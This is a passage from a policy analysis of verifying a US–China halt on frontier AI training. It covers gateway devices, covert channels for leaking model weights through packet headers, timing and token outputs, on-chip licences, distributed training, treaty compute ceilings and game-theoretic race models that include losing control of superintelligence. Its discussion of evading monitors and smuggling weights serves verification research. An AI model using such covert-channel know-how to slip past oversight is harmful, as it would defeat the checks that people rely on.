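The gateway also has to stop the host from hiding messages in ordinary traffic. The host could encode a message in fields of a data packet's header, such as the sequence number, so the gateway overwrites these fields with random numbers. It also sends packets on a fixed schedule, because the host could encode a message in the time between them.

Nobody has built the device. Cankaya and colleagues simulated it in software at about 39 megabits per second, while a single typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second, over 2,500 times as much. They expect proper hardware to reach that speed, since other researchers have built equipment that cleans packet headers at 100 gigabits per second. They estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months. That is cheap for something that could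 help to verify a treaty, and governments have little reason to wait for a treaty before funding it.

The largest remaining leak is in the AI model's own answers. As long as inspectors have to tolerate small differences when they re-run the work, a host can hide about 0.1 bits of information in each token, the word or part of a word that a model produces at each step. For a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens a second:

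200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

At that rate, a host could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This is a worst case, in which every chip is serving users and the host controls all the answers. A host could send only about 1,000 bits a day by faking hardware failures. Exactly repeatable inference would prevent most of the larger leak, so DeepSeek's software may also matter for arms control.

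The gateway is meant to stop the results of secret work from getting out, but it would not directly prevent the work. A host could still train a forbidden model, keep it inside the cluster and send out only short answers to important questions. Guards would also have to stop anyone from carrying the weights out on a pocket-sized drive.

Inspectors would need taps on the links inside the cluster to see the secret work itself. Baker and colleagues calculate that one such tap could fill a one-terabyte drive every ten seconds or less, so inspectors could store only a sample of the data. Nobody has worked out how to prove from such a sample that a cluster ran only the declared program. Taps between individual chips would reveal the most, but manufacturers would have to redesign some of their most advanced hardware to fit them.

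### Meters and licences inside the chip

A meter inside each chip could count its operations. Nvidia's H100 already has such counters, but engineers designed them for finding faults, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates them as the weakest option against a determined opponent. It describes two sturdier designs. In one, thousands of tiny security circuits spread across the chip each control part of its essential logic. Ten thousand of them would take up less than 1% of an H100. In the other, a separate processor sits with the AI chip in a tamper-proof case and monitors all the chip's instructions and data. This is easier to protect, but the whole design relies on that one processor, and nobody has published an estimate of how much it would slow the chip down.

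The same circuits could enforce a licence. The licence would let a chip run for a set time or do a set amount of work, after which the chip would slow down or stop until it received a new licence with a valid digital signature. The great advantage over the other methods is that this also works on chips whose location nobody knows, so a smuggled chip would soon be useless. Older chips without the feature would keep working as before.

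A licensing system could also be used as a weapon, because whoever issued the licences could shut down another country's AI industry by withholding them. Neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to give the other that power. Baker and colleagues suggest two ways to reduce the danger. The system could require several parties to agree before a chip lost its licence. Alternatively, the host country could issue its own licences from a few known machines while its rival watched the requests, so that the rival would know how many chips were in use but could not turn any off.

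The bigger difficulty is that people keep breaking secure chips. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop defeated an Intel security module that had a high official certification, and Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own and AMD's security technologies. A state with its own chip engineers could presumably do better than a student. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after making the chip. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion, and the world's stock at the end of 2026 is about 13 times as large in H100-equivalents.

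### Whether either side could trust the equipment

Both the host and its rival have to trust any monitoring device. The host has to believe that the device doesn't copy secrets for the rival or contain a hidden way to sabotage the data centre, and the rival has to believe that the host hasn't altered it to send false readings. Each side would probably distrust a device that the other had designed or made.

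Baker and colleagues recommend simple, open device designs that are the same for both countries. Each side would take apart and scan randomly chosen devices, and the host would keep the rest disconnected from the internet. These measures help but may not be enough. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Ilhan and others, which found that no single technique can give sufficient assurance that a highly capable opponent has not tampered with a chip. One possible attack changes only the trace chemicals in the silicon.

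The gateway design avoids the problem because it doesn't need a processor that both sides trust. The rival uses its own processor to compute the hashes. A passive optical splitter, which contains no processor, sends the host a copy of everything that goes to the rival, so the host can check that only hashes are leaving. To generate the random numbers for the packet headers, each country's device commits to a number before it sees the other's, and the gateway combines the two, so neither side can control the result. An optical splitter is far easier to check than a chip with billions of transistors, and the gateway design seems the most promising answer so far to the trust problem.

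It also helps that the equipment only has to reveal tampering, not prevent it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues for this standard, which the IAEA uses. A broken seal would not prove that a country had trained a forbidden model, but its rival would know that something was wrong and could demand an explanation or ask for the cluster to be turned off.

American and Chinese researchers, at least, are starting to share an interest in these methods. In November 2026 the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written by a joint group of Chinese and Western researchers. It sorts the approaches into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification and treats them as complementary. The group wants research and development that both countries can trust. This is sensible, because engineers from both sides could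 look for hidden functions while the design was still easy to change. The group also says that the methods vary in maturity and need more testing, and its proposals do not bind either government.

### Six layers and how long they would take

Because every method has gaps, Baker and colleagues would combine six largely independent layers. One uses security features inside the chips. Two use external devices (network taps, and sensors such as power meters), with separate computers to analyse the results. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and each country's intelligence services. In principle, any one layer could expose a violation, so a violator would have to defeat all six and involve more people with each device it tampered with.

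Large AI projects involve many people. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 named 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini named 1,254. To protect whistleblowers, the host would regularly send its staff to an office that the inspectors control. There, staff could compare their employer's declarations with their own work and report any mismatch. Every visit would last the same time, so the host could not tell who had reported something. A host could still limit a secret project to a small, loyal group.

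Estimates of how soon these checks could be ready depend mostly on whether they need new chips. Baker and colleagues think countries could quickly start using the layers that rely on people. They give no date for the technical layers, which they expect a host could get around until substantial research has been done. Harack and colleagues are more optimistic. They conclude that states cannot yet verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing, but probably could within a few years with a serious effort. Their summary table assumes five years of work. Their plan is meant to cope with rapid progress in algorithms, training spread across many small sites, and secret military uses of AI.

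On-chip meters would take longer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough chips have them. If manufacturers began in January 2027, the meters would become widespread sometime between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. By then, China may well be able to make large numbers of advanced chips without foreign suppliers, so nobody could require meters in those chips without Beijing's agreement.

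An agreement that took effect in 2027 would therefore have to start with inspectors, power meters and interviews, and add bandwidth limits as soon as they were ready. A government that wanted stronger proof in the first years would have to insist that its rival keep the largest clusters switched off.

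## How cheaper and more scattered training weakens a limit

A treaty can fix a limit on training, but developers need less and less hardware to build a model of a given ability, because algorithms and training data improve and chips get faster. New methods also let distant data centres train one model together. Prohibited training that requires a large, conspicuous site in 2027 might later fit into an ordinary commercial building. Published estimates of the rate of progress imply that this could take less than a year or more than five.

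### Better algorithms and data

Researchers usually express software progress as the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach the same capability. If that fall is threefold, a model that takes 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train now would take 3 × 10²⁵ in a year and 10²⁵ in two. Anson Ho and colleagues published the threefold figure, the best-known estimate, in 2024, using models from 2012 to 2023. It covers only pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho reviews newer evidence and guesses that the rate for all training is about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that it lies between twofold and fiftyfold.

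The highest estimates come from measuring how quickly developers catch up with a capability that somebody has already reached. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher (2025) took several levels of test performance and tracked the smallest amount of compute that had reached each one between 2023 and 2025. That amount fell by a median of 16-fold a year and a weighted average of nearly 60-fold. Scher forecast a 20-fold fall, with a range from 2 to 200. A critic objected that the results for single levels ran from 2-fold to 30,000-fold, which the critic said suggests an unreliable method, and that developers increasingly tune their models to the tests. The critic still expected roughly a 13-fold fall over the following year at one level.

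A controlled experiment gave a much lower figure, with the compute needed falling 1.57-fold a year. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models using the published methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025, and found that most of the fall came from better data. But their largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, a tiny fraction of a frontier run, and they left out reinforcement learning, which they credit with many of the gains of the last two years.

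Part of the gap between these figures comes from distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of the training compute. Ho notes that distillation does not let a developer go beyond what the largest models can already do. Under a cap on training, the fastest estimates would therefore apply to how quickly others could copy existing models, and progress beyond those models would probably be slower.

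Some gains also depend on having a lot of compute. Ho's 2024 estimate implies a 22,000-fold improvement between 2012 and 2023, but Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, could explain less than 100-fold at small scale. They attribute most of the progress they could explain to two changes that help large runs more than small ones: a better balance between model size and quantity of data, and the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which today's language models use. In their experiments, the transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach one level of performance and 29 times less to reach a higher one. They extrapolate this saving to about 350 times at the scale of 2023.

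Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute may substantially slow algorithmic progress. This is encouraging for advocates of a cap, though the extrapolation spans five orders of magnitude. The finding also matters more for future discoveries than for past ones. Their 2023 scale is about 10²² FLOP, so a violator with enough hidden chips for 10²⁴ FLOP would still get the full benefit of the transformer.

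### Faster chips and longer runs

The computing speed that a dollar buys in AI chips grows about 1.37-fold each year, according to Epoch AI figures cited in Rahman (2026), *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*. A training run still needs the same total FLOP, but faster chips let it fit into a smaller, cheaper building. OpenAI's power use per H100-equivalent also fell by a factor of about 1.3 a year on average between 2023 and 2025, which makes a site of a given computing power harder for satellites to spot. Stopping chip production would largely end this trend.

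Slower progress would also make longer training runs worthwhile. At present, a developer who trained one model for two years would lose to a rival who started later with better chips, better algorithms and more money. Rahman uses a simple formula for the longest run worth attempting, in which each growth rate is the natural logarithm of the yearly increase:

longest run in years = 1 ÷ (growth in hardware + growth in software + growth in spending)

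at current rates: 1 ÷ (0.31 + 1.10 + 1.25) ≈ 0.38, or 4.5 months

under a strict treaty: 1 ÷ (0.06 + 0.41 + 0.03) ≈ 2 years

The treaty figures assume that each year hardware still improves by 6%, software improves by 50% and spending rises by 3%. A violator who trained for two years would need less than a fifth of the chips required to finish in four and a half months. But whistleblowers and inspectors would have much longer to discover the project.

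### Training spread over many sites

Training normally needs fast links between chips, but newer methods let each group of chips work alone for many steps before sharing what it has learned. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś et al., 2025) reports that such methods often reduce this communication by a factor of up to 500, which may make training possible over ordinary internet connections.

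Large companies are interested in spreading out training mainly because no single place can supply enough electricity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10 GW training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Each site would be nearly as large as the biggest data centre operating today, so spreading out the work would not hide it.

Small companies and volunteers have also trained models over the internet. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) found that the compute used in the largest such runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for frontier models, but was still about 1,000 times less than frontier models used. These runs would catch up in five and a half years if both trends continued. Epoch AI thinks this is unlikely before 2030 because the organisers would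 struggle to gather enough chips. Scattering the work also wastes compute. By a rough extrapolation, training across 10,000 sites would take six times as many operations as training in one place.

A state or a rich company could buy the chips. Rahman concludes that a determined developer could exceed the training thresholds in current laws and draft treaties using only clusters too small to need registration, though the estimates are very uncertain for the largest runs. The finding is more credible because Rahman works at MIRI and it exposes a gap in MIRI's own draft treaty.

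A chip registry is the most promising countermeasure, because scattered training needs more chips in total and a large purchase is harder to hide than a small building. Rahman would add whistleblower programmes, short-notice inspections and a registration rule that counts a cluster's memory as well as its speed. Watching internet traffic would probably achieve little.

Scattered training also weakens the case for limiting bandwidth inside declared data centres. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a warning by Al Ramiah and colleagues, who proposed their own treaty in 2025, that the value of such limits is "increasingly questionable". It adds that if distributed training keeps scaling up, frontier runs could become physically undetectable within a decade.

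### When a large run becomes hard to see

Suppose a dangerous capability takes a training run on 100,000 H100-equivalents today. Satellites can usually find sites down to about 10,000 if nobody hides them, so the question is how long it will take for the requirement to fall tenfold. At threefold a year:

log 10 ÷ log 3 ≈ 2.1 years

The table repeats this for other rates, with the length of the run held fixed. The last column uses the largest cluster that MIRI's draft treaty would leave unregistered.

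| Yearly fall in compute needed | Basis | Below 10,000 | Below 1,000 | Below 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Rahman's assumption under a strict treaty | 5.7 years | 11 years | 22 years |
| 1.57-fold | Patel and Han's small experiments | 5.1 years | 10 years | 19 years |
| 3-fold | Ho's 2024 estimate | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 8 years |
| 10-fold | Ho's current guess | 1 year | 2 years | 3.8 years |
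| 20-fold | Scher's forecast for catching up | 9 months | 18 months | 2.9 years |

More efficient chips shorten these times. If software improves threefold a year and power use per chip-equivalent also falls 1.3-fold a year, the site's power demand drops from 100 MW to 10 MW in 1.7 years instead of 2.1.

### Why draft limits differ by a factor of a thousand

Four proposals from 2025 set a ceiling on training runs: MIRI's draft treaty, the one by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre. The table is based on a comparison by Koopmanschap and Barten, with speeds converted into the equivalent number of H100 chips.

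| Proposal | Forbidden training runs | Monitored or licensed runs | Limits on clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Above 10²² FLOP | Monitored above 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | None specified | None specified |
| Miotti and colleagues | Above 10²⁷ FLOP | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | Licensed above 100 H100s, forbidden above 10,000 |
| Aguirre | Above 10²⁷ FLOP | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | Licensed above 1,000 H100s, forbidden above 100,000 |

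Scher and colleagues chose a low ceiling because nobody knows how large a training run must be to produce a dangerous model, and they think a limit that is too high would be far worse than one that is too low. Their ceiling would have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model trained with about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. They also set a stricter ceiling of 10²³ FLOP for further training of an existing model. By contrast, a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP was above the training compute of every model known in 2025, so companies could have continued much as before for a time.

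A low ceiling leaves room for progress in training efficiency, but violations are harder to detect. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, a training run that takes 10²⁷ FLOP today will take 10²⁴ in a little over six years. If it falls tenfold a year, the same drop will happen in three years.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed banning models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and regulating those above 10²¹. OpenAI's GPT-4, at an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, had already passed that ceiling. The draft called for a review at least once a year because Miotti expected that the ceiling would have to come down as algorithms improved. Two years later, however, Miotti and colleagues proposed a ceiling a thousand times higher. Drafters probably choose a number partly by what they think governments and companies would accept.

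### Restricting the research itself

Governments could lower the limit every year, but Scher and colleagues point out that governments would eventually have to monitor home computers, which might be impossible and would certainly be wrong. Algorithmic progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer alone cut the compute needed about sevenfold, equal to nearly two years of progress at the average rate. MIRI's draft treaty therefore forbids research that would advance frontier AI or make the treaty harder to verify.

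In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) lists 28 measures that could help rivals check compliance with such a ban, without deciding exactly which research the ban should cover. To find secret projects, governments could offer informants and their families asylum and let an international judge approve search warrants. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic would have to declare themselves and accept closer supervision. They might have resident auditors, as every American nuclear power plant has had since 1978, or AI systems that read all their code and report only suspected violations.

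Inspectors would also examine the code of large training runs for unfamiliar methods. A secret team might still discover a better algorithm, but using it on a monitored cluster would reveal the discovery.

The main weakness of a limit on computing hardware is that early research needs very little of it. About half of the innovations behind two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop, and Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret team would eventually need more chips to test them. It would also need scarce experts. Scher guesses that a legal ban would cut frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, but calls the figure speculative. Once AI systems can do the research themselves, a secret project will need only chips and a copy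 of a capable model.

Companies would object that auditors could leak their trade secrets, and governments would worry about military secrets. Automated code review would expose less, but each side would have to trust the AI doing the reviewing and be sure that it was given all the code.

The threat to civil liberties is more serious. Some of the 28 measures would put monitoring software on researchers' work devices, keep personal phones out of their offices, or subject them to sting operations and lie detectors. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that polygraphs are of doubtful reliability and warn that governments could misuse the system for surveillance and political repression. But they argue that the present course is more dangerous, because a handful of people could end up controlling a superintelligence with little public oversight. That argument will persuade only people who think superintelligence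 is fairly close, and it doesn't protect a researcher whose government abuses the rules.

Scientists would also lose some freedom to choose and publish their work. High-risk researchers would register their plans in advance and submit results for review before publication. American law already treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment somebody produces it, but computer scientists are used to sharing code openly. Reviewers would probably block some harmless work and approve some that turned out to be dangerous, because it is hard to predict what a research idea will lead to.

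Governments could avoid many of these problems by starting with whistleblower protections and checks on the code of large training runs. Scher rates both as especially useful, and neither requires authorities to watch every computer scientist.

### Months or years

People disagree about whether a compute limit would delay AI development by months or years. Developers catch up with one another quickly, which supports the shorter estimate, but Gundlach and colleagues' evidence that progress slows without more compute supports the longer one. Both estimates may be right, for different models. A limit would probably keep others from matching today's best models for only a year or so, since they could learn from those models' outputs. It could delay more capable models for longer, perhaps two to six years, if it also slowed research and governments controlled the supply of chips.

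Automated research could make even the lower end of that range too optimistic. Ho gives about a 15% chance that, once AI systems take over AI research, software efficiency would improve 100,000-fold in a year, so that a training run that had needed 100,000 chips would need one. Ho thinks it more likely that a shortage of compute for large experiments will prevent this. Scher and colleagues want a halt before anyone trains an AI that can do much of this research.

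## Why a state may refuse to cut first

A government that wants a halt and believes inspectors could verify it may still refuse to switch off its own machines first, for fear of falling behind. Whether two such governments could agree to stop depends on how each ranks four possible outcomes: both stop, neither stops, only it stops, or only its rival stops. Much of the debate over a mutual halt is about this ranking.

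### Four payoffs

Suppose that two states each decide whether to halt frontier training or race ahead, without knowing what the other will decide. Game theorists label the payoffs to one of them as follows:

| | Rival halts | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State halts** | R | S |
| **State races** | T | P |

If T > R > P > S, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. Racing gives a state a better outcome whatever its rival does, because T is more than R and P is more than S. Both states therefore race and get P, although both would prefer R. A promise to halt would not prevent this, because each state would break it even if it were certain that the other would keep its word.

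Suppose a state's payoff is R if both states halt, T if it races while its rival halts, P if both race, and S if it halts while its rival races. If R > T ≥ P > S for both states, they are in a trust dilemma. Each does best by halting if its rival halts and by racing if its rival races. Mutual halt and mutual race are both stable, because neither state gains by changing course alone. Each state's choice therefore depends on how confident it is that the other will halt.

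If p is the probability that the rival halts, the expected payoffs are:

halting: pR + (1 − p)S

racing: pT + (1 − p)P

Halting is at least as good when p(R − T) ≥ (1 − p)(P − S), or:

p ≥ (P − S) ÷ ((R − T) + (P − S))

P − S is what a state loses by halting when its rival races, and R − T is what it loses by racing when its rival would have halted. The table shows, for some invented payoffs, how confident a state must be that its rival will halt for halting to be the better choice.

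| Case | R | T | P | S | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 67% |
| Racing is much less attractive | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 20% |
| Halting alone is much worse | 4 | 3 | 2 | −2 | 80% |
| Racing alone beats a mutual halt | 4 | 5 | 2 | 0 | No level is enough |

A state that halts alone is weaker and still exposed to its rival's AI. If the rival loses control of a system, the disaster could reach both countries, so a state deciding whether to halt has to consider that risk as well as the disadvantage of falling behind.

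But a shared disaster would also lower T and P. If it lowers T, P and S by 1 each in the starting case, P − S stays at 2 but R − T rises from 1 to 2, and the confidence needed falls from 67% to 50%. A danger that threatens everybody can therefore make it easier to agree on a halt, even though it makes halting alone worse.

### The security dilemma

Political scientists were studying this problem long before anyone applied it to AI. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, began with Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Each would rather share a stag than catch a rabbit, but one who expects the others to wander off will go after a rabbit too. (This is why game theorists also call a trust dilemma a stag hunt.)

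States find it harder to cooperate than the hunters in a stag hunt do. Leaders cannot bind their successors, so a state that is peaceful today may not be in ten years. Many of the things a state does to protect itself also make its neighbours less safe, a problem known as the security dilemma. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy to guard its shipping lanes, but the same navy could seize German trade and colonies. AI has a similar problem, since a cluster that a government builds to defend its networks could also train a model to attack another state's.

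Jervis quotes a British army memo from 1903 about building a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memo considered what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia did, and if both did, and concluded that Britain should build. It never mentioned the possibility that neither would. Anyone who argues that a country must race because its rival might race makes the same mistake if they leave out the possibility that neither races.

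Jervis thinks that fear of being exploited (a low S) drives the dilemma more than anything else. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could take a relaxed view of trouble in Europe because it was an island and had time to respond, but Austria had strong neighbours and could not safely wait. Americans had a similar argument about the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States was far enough ahead to survive if the Soviets got the bomb first, while supporters thought catastrophe would then be "all but certain".

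Trying to reassure a rival can also be a mistake. Jervis notes that British leaders in the 1930s treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances, partly because they believed that mutual fear had caused the First World War. Someone who assumes that a rival is racing to build AI only out of fear could make the same mistake.

States may also care about how well they do compared with a rival (relative gains). Suppose each state subtracts a tenth of its rival's payoff from its own. In the starting case, R falls to 3.6, P to 1.8 and S to −0.3, while T stays at 3 because the rival gets nothing. The confidence needed rises from 67% to 78%. If each state subtracts more than a quarter, T exceeds R and the trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Two hostile states could therefore fail to agree on a halt that would leave both better off.

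### How shared danger changes the choice

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for the American research organisation RAND, works out the payoffs for two countries from a few assumptions. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military work. In the model, each country either develops AGI at a normal pace or accelerates and spends less effort on safety. The first to develop it receives A and the other receives B. If only one country accelerates, the slower one still wins with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both payoffs fall by c to reflect the added danger.

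Accelerating therefore brings an expected gain of

g = (0.5 − x) × (A − B)

If g is greater than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If g is less than c, they are in a trust dilemma. In that case, with these payoffs, the formula above gives the confidence needed as g ÷ c.

The more dangerous acceleration is, the easier it is to agree on restraint. If A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, then g = 2. When c is 1, both countries accelerate. When c is 4, each will hold back if it is at least 50% sure that the other will, and when c is 10, 20% is enough.

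Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In this model, two players are already racing to deploy AGI, the winner takes almost everything, and a disaster would ruin both. A player that waits is still exposed to its rival's disaster, so the size of the disaster does not affect its choice between deploying and waiting. Tan finds a "suicide region" in which both players rationally deploy although the expected result is a loss, and this region grows as the possible disaster gets worse. Smaller accidents would not stop the race either, because the prize for winning would remain.

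The two results can be reconciled. A shared cost also cancels out of P − S in the two-state game, but not out of R − T. A state that is certain its rival will race compares only P with S, so the shared danger cannot change its decision. Tan makes much the same point about the RAND paper, which covers a choice made before the race begins, whereas Tan treats the rival's acceleration as the default. Greater danger encourages stopping only if each side thinks the other might stop.

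*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) offers some hope for a race that has already begun. It models two players who can see what the other is doing and can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and the risk of disaster rises as the most capable AI gets further ahead of that research. The paper studies equilibria in which each player's choice depends on the current state of the race. When the risk is low, racing is the only such equilibrium. At intermediate risk, racing and restraint are both possible, and at high risk racing is no longer an equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh wrote the model about companies but think it may also apply to the United States and China.

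The result probably differs from Tan's because Tan's players take one irreversible step that decides the contest, while Fudenberg and Koh's can respond to each other's moves. AI development has looked more like the second case so far, since companies release a series of models and their rivals react. It could become more like the first if a company kept a far stronger model secret. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when capabilities stay hidden until deployment, because a player who cheats can build a larger lead before anyone responds.

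States can also try to slow each other down. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper (Root, 2026), finds that cooperation between the United States and China would bring the most economic growth, but that in a single round the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Repeated rounds, powerful new weapons and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike make the rivalry worse. Root finds room for cooperation only after adding risks that build up over time, such as misuse or loss of control.

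The models can show which beliefs lead to which choice, but their results depend on payoffs that nobody has measured. In the RAND model, countries that show restraint are still developing AGI, only more carefully, and one of them is certain to get it. The model therefore describes a slower race much better than it describes two countries with their data centres switched off.

### Whether a race defeats its own purpose

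*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the usual case for racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly everything, undermines itself. Supporters of racing expect the first country to build it to gain a decisive military advantage. If they are right, a rival might attack the project before it succeeds. An AI that could defeat a superpower's army would also be extremely dangerous if its makers lost control of it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge could overpower their own country's institutions, so an American victory might not preserve American democracy.

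One analysis concludes that the AI race is a trust dilemma. In its illustrative payoffs, a state gets 10 if both states halt, 2 if it continues while its rival halts, 1 if both continue, and 0 if it halts alone. With these payoffs, a state should halt if it is at least 11% confident that its rival will, so even quite unreliable inspections might give it enough confidence.

In a much less encouraging example from the same paper, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control of its own. A state that cares only about survival will build, because 10% is the smaller risk. It would hold back only if it were more than 90% confident that China would not build.

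Both examples are trust dilemmas, but one requires about eight times as much confidence as the other. Katzke and Futerman can fairly reply that the second example leaves out the risks of war and of a takeover at home, which would make building less attractive. But even if the race is a trust dilemma, trust may be hard to achieve. A state that expects to win and thinks it can probably control the result may demand near certainty that its rivals will stop too before it stops.

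### Close races and what rivals know

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) was among the first papers to model how competition erodes safety. In the model, each team has a random level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its project succeeds with probability equal to its safety level and otherwise ends in disaster.

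Teams also have an "enmity" between 0 and 1, which measures how much they mind losing. A team at 0 doesn't care who builds the AI, while a team at 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Enmity is close to a concern for relative gains. The table shows the chance of disaster with two teams when skipping all precautions helps a team as much as the largest possible difference in capability.

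| Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Reducing enmity lowers the chance of disaster in every column of the table. Adding teams usually raises it. With five teams, full enmity and no information, the chance is 80%.

When everyone knows both teams' capabilities, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows, so close races are the most dangerous. The leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity. With full enmity, a leader with a lead of 0.3 accepts a 70% chance of disaster, while one with a lead of 1 can be completely safe.

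This is not an argument against inspections, because the teams in this model cannot agree to stop and use what they learn only to decide how many precautions to drop. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, players can slow down in response to each other, and openness helps. Inspections would work best if they showed that a state is keeping to the limit without revealing how good its models are. The methods that compare fingerprints of data or give only a "pass" or "fail" could do this, if they work.

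### Leaders and followers

The United States has received about 7.2 times as much AI compute as China since 2022, although most of the models above treat the two sides as equals. If both cut their compute by the same percentage, that ratio would stay the same, and a long halt could make China's disadvantage permanent just as its chip industry was starting to catch up.

A common ceiling would have the opposite effect. If both countries had to come down to China's present level, the United States would give up 86% of its compute and China would give up none. The country with more compute is therefore likely to propose equal percentage cuts, and the country with less is likely to propose a common ceiling. Each can honestly call its own proposal fair.

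A leader that cuts alone spends its lead. Suppose the United States stopped adding chips and China's stock tripled every year, as the world's did in 2025:

log 7.2 ÷ log 3 ≈ 1.8 years

China could not get chips nearly that fast at present, so the American lead in hardware would last longer. The lead in models is probably shorter, because developers copy one another quickly. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) calculates that a leader whose follower is six months behind could pause alone for about 12 months before the follower overtook it. That figure is closer to an assumption than a forecast, because the paper's model was set up to give a 12-month catch-up time.

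A lead also makes it easier for a state to cut first. Jervis's reasoning implies that a state can wait to see what its rival does if being cheated would not harm it badly. A state two years ahead could halt for three months, check whether its rival followed, and start again if it did not, but a state only three months ahead could lose its lead by doing the same.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) show in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* how the size of the lead changes the game between rival states. In their model, a state that races and wins runs a 15% risk of catastrophe, while a state that pauses runs none. They measure the harm from losing control of superintelligence relative to the benefit of winning safely. They find four possible outcomes: both states pause, both race, both face a trust dilemma, or the leader pauses while the follower races, which they call "Subversion".

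The table applies their formulas to a contest in which the loser gets nothing and there is little uncertainty about the technology. In the unequal case, the leader has an 88% chance of winning if both sides make the same choice.

| C | Equal rivals | Clear leader |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.4 | Both race | Both race |
| 1.4 to 1.6 | Both race | Leader pauses, follower races |
| 1.6 to 3.6 | Trust dilemma | Leader pauses, follower races |
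| 3.6 to 8.9 | Trust dilemma | Both pause |
| Above 8.9 | Both pause | Both pause |

The leader has less to gain from racing because it will probably win anyway. The follower is likely to lose unless it takes a risk, so it must fear catastrophe more than the leader does before it will stop. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the follower similarly races until it catches up, while the leader decides when to pause.

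If racing carries a 5% risk instead of 15%, C has to reach about 2.9 instead of 1.6 before equal rivals have any chance of a stable pause. Roussel and colleagues base the 15% figure on surveys of AI researchers, many of whom gave at least a 10% chance of a disastrous outcome. But those surveys asked about AI in general, not how much risk a country adds by racing. The model also assumes that pausing removes the risk completely.

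In the formulas, one state still wins even when both pause, usually the leader. This helps explain why the follower is so reluctant to pause. If the data centres were actually shut down, nobody would win, and a follower that expected to lose the race might welcome that more than the leader would. The follower's attitude would then depend on whether it expected to catch up later.

### Whether winning would be decisive

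The case for racing is strongest if whoever comes first gains a permanent advantage. Katzke and Futerman think this would require a sudden leap in military power and an AI that could stop a nuclear-armed rival from retaliating. If AI improved gradually, other countries could roughly keep up. Nobody has built such a system, so officials have to judge without direct evidence whether a permanent advantage is possible.

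In the RAND model, halving the difference between winning and losing (A − B) halves the gain from acceleration. If that difference is 4 instead of 8, and c is 4, the confidence needed falls from 50% to 25%. Abraham and colleagues also mention that the losing country might benefit from the winner's work, which would weaken the reason to hurry. Distillation makes such a benefit plausible for AI.

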